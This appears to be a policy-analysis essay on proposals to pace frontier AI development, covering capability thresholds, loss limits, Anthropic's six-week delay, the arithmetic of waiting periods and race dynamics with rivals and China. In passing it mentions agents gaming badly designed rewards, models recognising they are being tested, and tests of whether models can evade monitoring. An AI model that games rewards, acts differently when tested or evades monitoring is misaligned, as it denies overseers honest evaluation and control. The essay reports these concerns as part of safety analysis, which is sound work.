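| Amodei's legal thresholds | A model passes a capability threshold set by a qualified agency | Safety improvements that match the gain in capability |
| Pachocki's loss limits | Pretraining loss falls to an agreed level | A set milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour |
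| Altman and Brockman's thresholds | A model reaches a threshold, judged by perplexity and other tests | Sufficient safeguards, starting with proof that people can monitor the models |

Diario TI notes that Amodei gives no values for his thresholds. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

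In his reply of 4 December, reported in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, Kaplan welcomed shared measures but objected to using loss alone as a limit. He argued that loss misses what reinforcement learning adds, so such a limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. He also said companies would have a reason to game the measure. If they could not improve pretraining, they might rely more on reinforcement learning, in which a badly designed reward can teach agents to chase scores.

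Anthropic's recent test results give this last worry some support. Its automated misalignment scores fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2 as the underlying pretrained models grew, so holding back pretraining might not produce better-behaved models. Kaplan cautions that these scores are getting harder to interpret because models are increasingly aware that they are being tested. He would combine several measures, including capability tests after training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a waiting period before a company uses a new model to build its successor.

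### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic has already postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei says no security incident prompted the delay, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo de la IA de vanguardia*. Anthropic wants to use the time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Dozens of technical staff have moved to safety and security work, and Diario TI reports that more than 100 others will join them.

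Amodei calls the delay "very substantial" because leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The delay may be a large commercial sacrifice, but it adds only about a third of a research cycle. SpaceX took more than six weeks to correct a timing error and launch its next rocket, which was unusually fast.

Delaying pretraining also doesn't stop capabilities from rising, because Anthropic can do more reinforcement learning on models it has already pretrained. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's capability index rose from 130 to 140 between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with almost no change in loss.

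Anthropic told investors in October that it was delaying a new base model by more than a month. Tech Trenches points out that outsiders cannot check this, because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when pretraining starts. It still believes the company did postpone something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

### The arithmetic of delay

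The table converts delays of different lengths into the units used earlier. The research cycles show how much time alignment researchers would gain. The other columns show how much ordinary progress a complete halt would postpone, based on the recent pace of OpenAI's releases and the 14 points a year by which the frontier is rising on Epoch AI's capabilities index.

| Delay | Research cycles gained | Releases postponed | Flagship generations postponed | Index points postponed |
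| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14 days | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.5 |
| 6 weeks | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 1.6 |
| 90 days | 0.7 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 3.5 |
| 1 year | 3 | 6 | 0.9 | 14 |
| 2 years | 6 | 12 | 1.8 | 28 |

An extra year helps more when critical capabilities are close. If they are one year away, the extra year doubles the number of research cycles from three to six. If they are ten years away, it raises the number from 30 to 33.

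An extra year or two is very short compared with the 75 years aircraft engineers took to manage metal fatigue, or the century or more bridge builders took to allow for wind. It looks more useful when compared with the length of single investigations. The Franklin Institute tested the main theories of boiler explosions in five years, and the Farnborough researchers found the Comet's weakness within months. In a year or two, alignment researchers could plausibly settle a few important questions, but they would have to be very lucky to build a predictive discipline.

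The 60-to-90-day waiting period would add less than its length suggests, because a company could keep developing its next model with people and older AI systems. If w is the length of the wait, and s₁ and s₂ are the speeds of research with the old model and the new one, then:

delay = w × (1 − s₁/s₂)

If the new model would make research 1.5 times as fast as the old one does, a 90-day wait delays progress by 30 days. If it would make research 20 times as fast, the delay is about 86 days. The rule therefore has little effect while AI contributes modestly to research, but a large effect if AI begins to take it over, which is when Amodei most wants to slow development.

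Anthropic has adopted a voluntary version of this rule with a 14-day wait, which would delay progress by less than five days in the first example. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) attacks the 14-day rule in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He supposes that Anthropic builds six more generations of Claude after self-improvement takes off, in which case the waits would total at most 84 days. Häggström had earlier compared AI developers to people driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He says Amodei is offering to slow down to 85 km/h, while Häggström wants the developers to stop the car.

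With limits on loss, the delay depends on how long a developer takes to meet the safety condition. If companies agreed on a series of limits 0.05 apart, OpenAI would have taken more than two years to get from one limit to the next at the rate Cotra and Denain estimate for the years before 2026. At the 2026 rate, it would take just under four months, less than one research cycle. The company would then have to wait until it could show that people could still monitor its models. That might happen at once, or it might take years if nobody knew how to meet the condition. A fixed waiting period, by contrast, ends whether or not researchers have learned anything, unless an agency extends it.

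### What researchers could do with the time

NDTV Profit lists four uses Amodei has in mind for a slowdown: fixing weaknesses in monitoring and sandboxes, alignment research, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), and better tests. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz quotes a longer list from Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic. It includes detailed outside audits of individual incidents and a much better science of how AI behaviour develops.

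Much of this work suits a slowdown because it uses models that already exist. OpenAI does not know why reinforcement learning began to increase its models' control over their written reasoning in 2026. Researchers could investigate by training versions of an existing model in different ways, and check whether a remedy still works after months of further training. They could also fully investigate an incident before the next model went into use.

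Extra time would not add model generations, though. If all developers stopped at today's level for two years, researchers would complete about six cycles on the same generation of models. Unlike an indefinite halt, waiting periods and thresholds would still let developers build a slightly more capable model and then stop to study it.

### Research that cannot run in parallel

Some alignment problems may need long periods of thought that extra staff cannot shorten. If solving one takes 20 year-long steps that must be done in order, a thousand researchers would still need 20 years. Nate Soares has argued that some research is like this because one person has to think deeply about many ideas and combine them.

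The essay *Anthropic, and taking “technical philosophy” more seriously* applies this argument to Anthropic. Its author asks whether alignment will take 10 to 30 years of serial research. One reason it might is that researchers would have to define abstract goals precisely enough to survive extreme optimisation by a system that understands the world better than they do. The author complains that Anthropic had prepared people for a slowdown of 6 to 12 months but not for one of more than a decade, and thinks that even a 15% chance of needing 10 to 30 years would make racing ahead unreasonable. Anthropic employee Zac Hatfield-Dodds put the chance that alignment requires a pause of ten years or more at 2% to 5%, though he might give a much higher chance that it needs some years of serial research.

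These estimates matter because a delay only changes the outcome if it gets researchers past the finish. If R is the research time they need, T is the time left without a delay and d is the delay, then:

P(ready in time) = P(R ≤ T + d)

Suppose there is a 40% chance that researchers need no more than three years, a 25% chance that they need three to five, a 20% chance that they need five to ten, and a 15% chance that they need longer. With three years left, a two-year delay raises the chance that they finish in time from 40% to 65%. It does not help in the cases that need more than ten years. Someone who considers those cases likely will think Amodei's extra year or two would make little difference.

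AI could shorten serial research if it could do the thinking itself. A system that worked through each of the 20 steps ten times as fast would finish in two years. But somebody would have to judge whether each step was right, and people find errors hardest to spot in this kind of research. The essay also raises the concern that language models steer researchers towards problems the models are good at solving.

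### Carlsmith's case for restraint

Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, argues in a 2026 essay that safety research takes time even if AI systems do most of it. Some opponents of a slowdown accept that in some realistic scenarios humanity survives only by holding AI back. He writes that their plan in those scenarios amounts to dying. He wants governments and companies to develop the means to slow AI now, so they can use them if evidence of danger grows.

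He also estimates the harm from waiting. About 0.75% of people die each year, and he uses 0.1% as a rough annual risk of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI. If safe superintelligence would end both dangers, another year of delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by more than roughly 0.1 to 1 percentage points, depending on how much weight one gives to future generations.

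Suppose the first year of delay lowers the risk by 5 percentage points and each later year lowers it by half as much as the year before. Waiting would then be worthwhile for three years if compared only with the death rate of people alive today, or for six if compared only with the risk to humanity's future. Carlsmith thinks a delay of at least a few years would probably be worth it if the world could coordinate perfectly. For the same reason, he opposes making a formal proof of safety a condition for resuming development.

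### Would less cautious developers catch up?

A single company's delay may hardly change when AI reaches critical capabilities. Suppose three companies would reach them in 36, 38 and 40 months. If the first waits a year, the second still reaches them in month 38, so researchers gain two months instead of twelve. Freedom Bunker notes that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, while Anthropic was postponing its next model.

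Anthropic has used this argument. In February 2026 it dropped its pledge to pause if its models outpaced its ability to keep them safe. Kaplan said such commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks the danger is now great enough that it is rational for one company to stop alone, and that doing so would make it easier for others to follow.

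Carlsmith gives an example with two countries. If only one races, the risk of human extinction is 50% if it is the more careful country and 60% if it is the less careful one. If neither races, the risk is 10%. A country that expects its rival to race may then prefer to race too, but one that expects its rival to hold back has a strong reason to do the same. Assuming that a rival will cheat can therefore help cause the race. The argument for holding back fails if one side thinks the danger is imaginary.

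China is the rival Americans mention most. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models. If US companies held back new models for six months, the models available for Chinese companies to copy would be about six months older, and the gap might barely change. Limits on computing power or automated research would shrink the American lead, but probably not eliminate it, according to ChinaTalk. Delaying releases protects that lead best, but it does not by itself slow research inside the companies, so it may add the least time before critical capabilities.

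### Would a pause end in a larger jump?

Carlsmith also worries that chips and training methods could keep improving during a pause, making the first model trained afterward much more capable than the last one before it. If the pause lasted two years and progress continued at the recent rate, the new model could score 28 points higher on Epoch's index, a larger gap than the one between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Researchers would have had more time, but they would have no intermediate models to learn from, and their findings would have to carry over across that gap.

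His answer is to keep limits in place at every new level of capability instead of lifting them all at once. After a pause, developers could build models in small steps and study each before making the next. This would prevent the jump only if companies still obeyed the limits after the pause, when some would be eager to make up for lost time.

### Can researchers make progress without newer models?

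The best AI models are also research tools, so a slowdown could delay alignment work too. In Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, quotes the company as saying that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei, however, thinks a company can still influence its rivals' safety practices from behind, though leading makes it easier, and he admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

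Exempting safety work from the waiting period partly answers this objection. For 60 to 90 days, a company could use its newest model for alignment research but not to develop a successor, which would speed up alignment research relative to capabilities research. But companies would have to be honest about which work counts as alignment research. For example, a better way to make agents follow long instructions could count as alignment work and also make the next model more useful.

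### Who would accept a slowdown?

Some people in the industry object to giving officials this power. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argues that the regulator is a single point of failure in Amodei's plan, because Amodei writes at length about aligning AI without addressing how to align the people who could switch it off. Le Pogam also expects rules written for companies with large legal teams to protect those companies from competition, according to Freedom Bunker. Amodei would apply the law only to frontier companies, which helps smaller developers but doesn't address the fear that officials will misuse their power.

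Mowshowitz supports much of the plan but doubts it would be forceful enough. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he warns that a company could meet a legal duty to assess its risks without taking the assessment seriously. Senator Bernie Sanders wants a quicker and simpler response. In August he wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to demand that they pause, citing their own past promises to do so.

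Carlsmith considers serious international restraint unlikely at present, but he expects political will to change as AI affects more people's lives. A moderate slowdown may also cost companies less than they fear. According to Inc. Russia, Matt Murphy, a partner at Menlo Ventures, calls talk of slowing down a distraction, yet says that 20% to 30% slower progress would not change the industry's economics. His firm has a stake in Anthropic worth about $14 billion, so he has an interest in reassuring investors. If he is right, the industry could absorb 25% slower progress, which would stretch three years of development into four and give alignment researchers the same three extra cycles as a year's pause.
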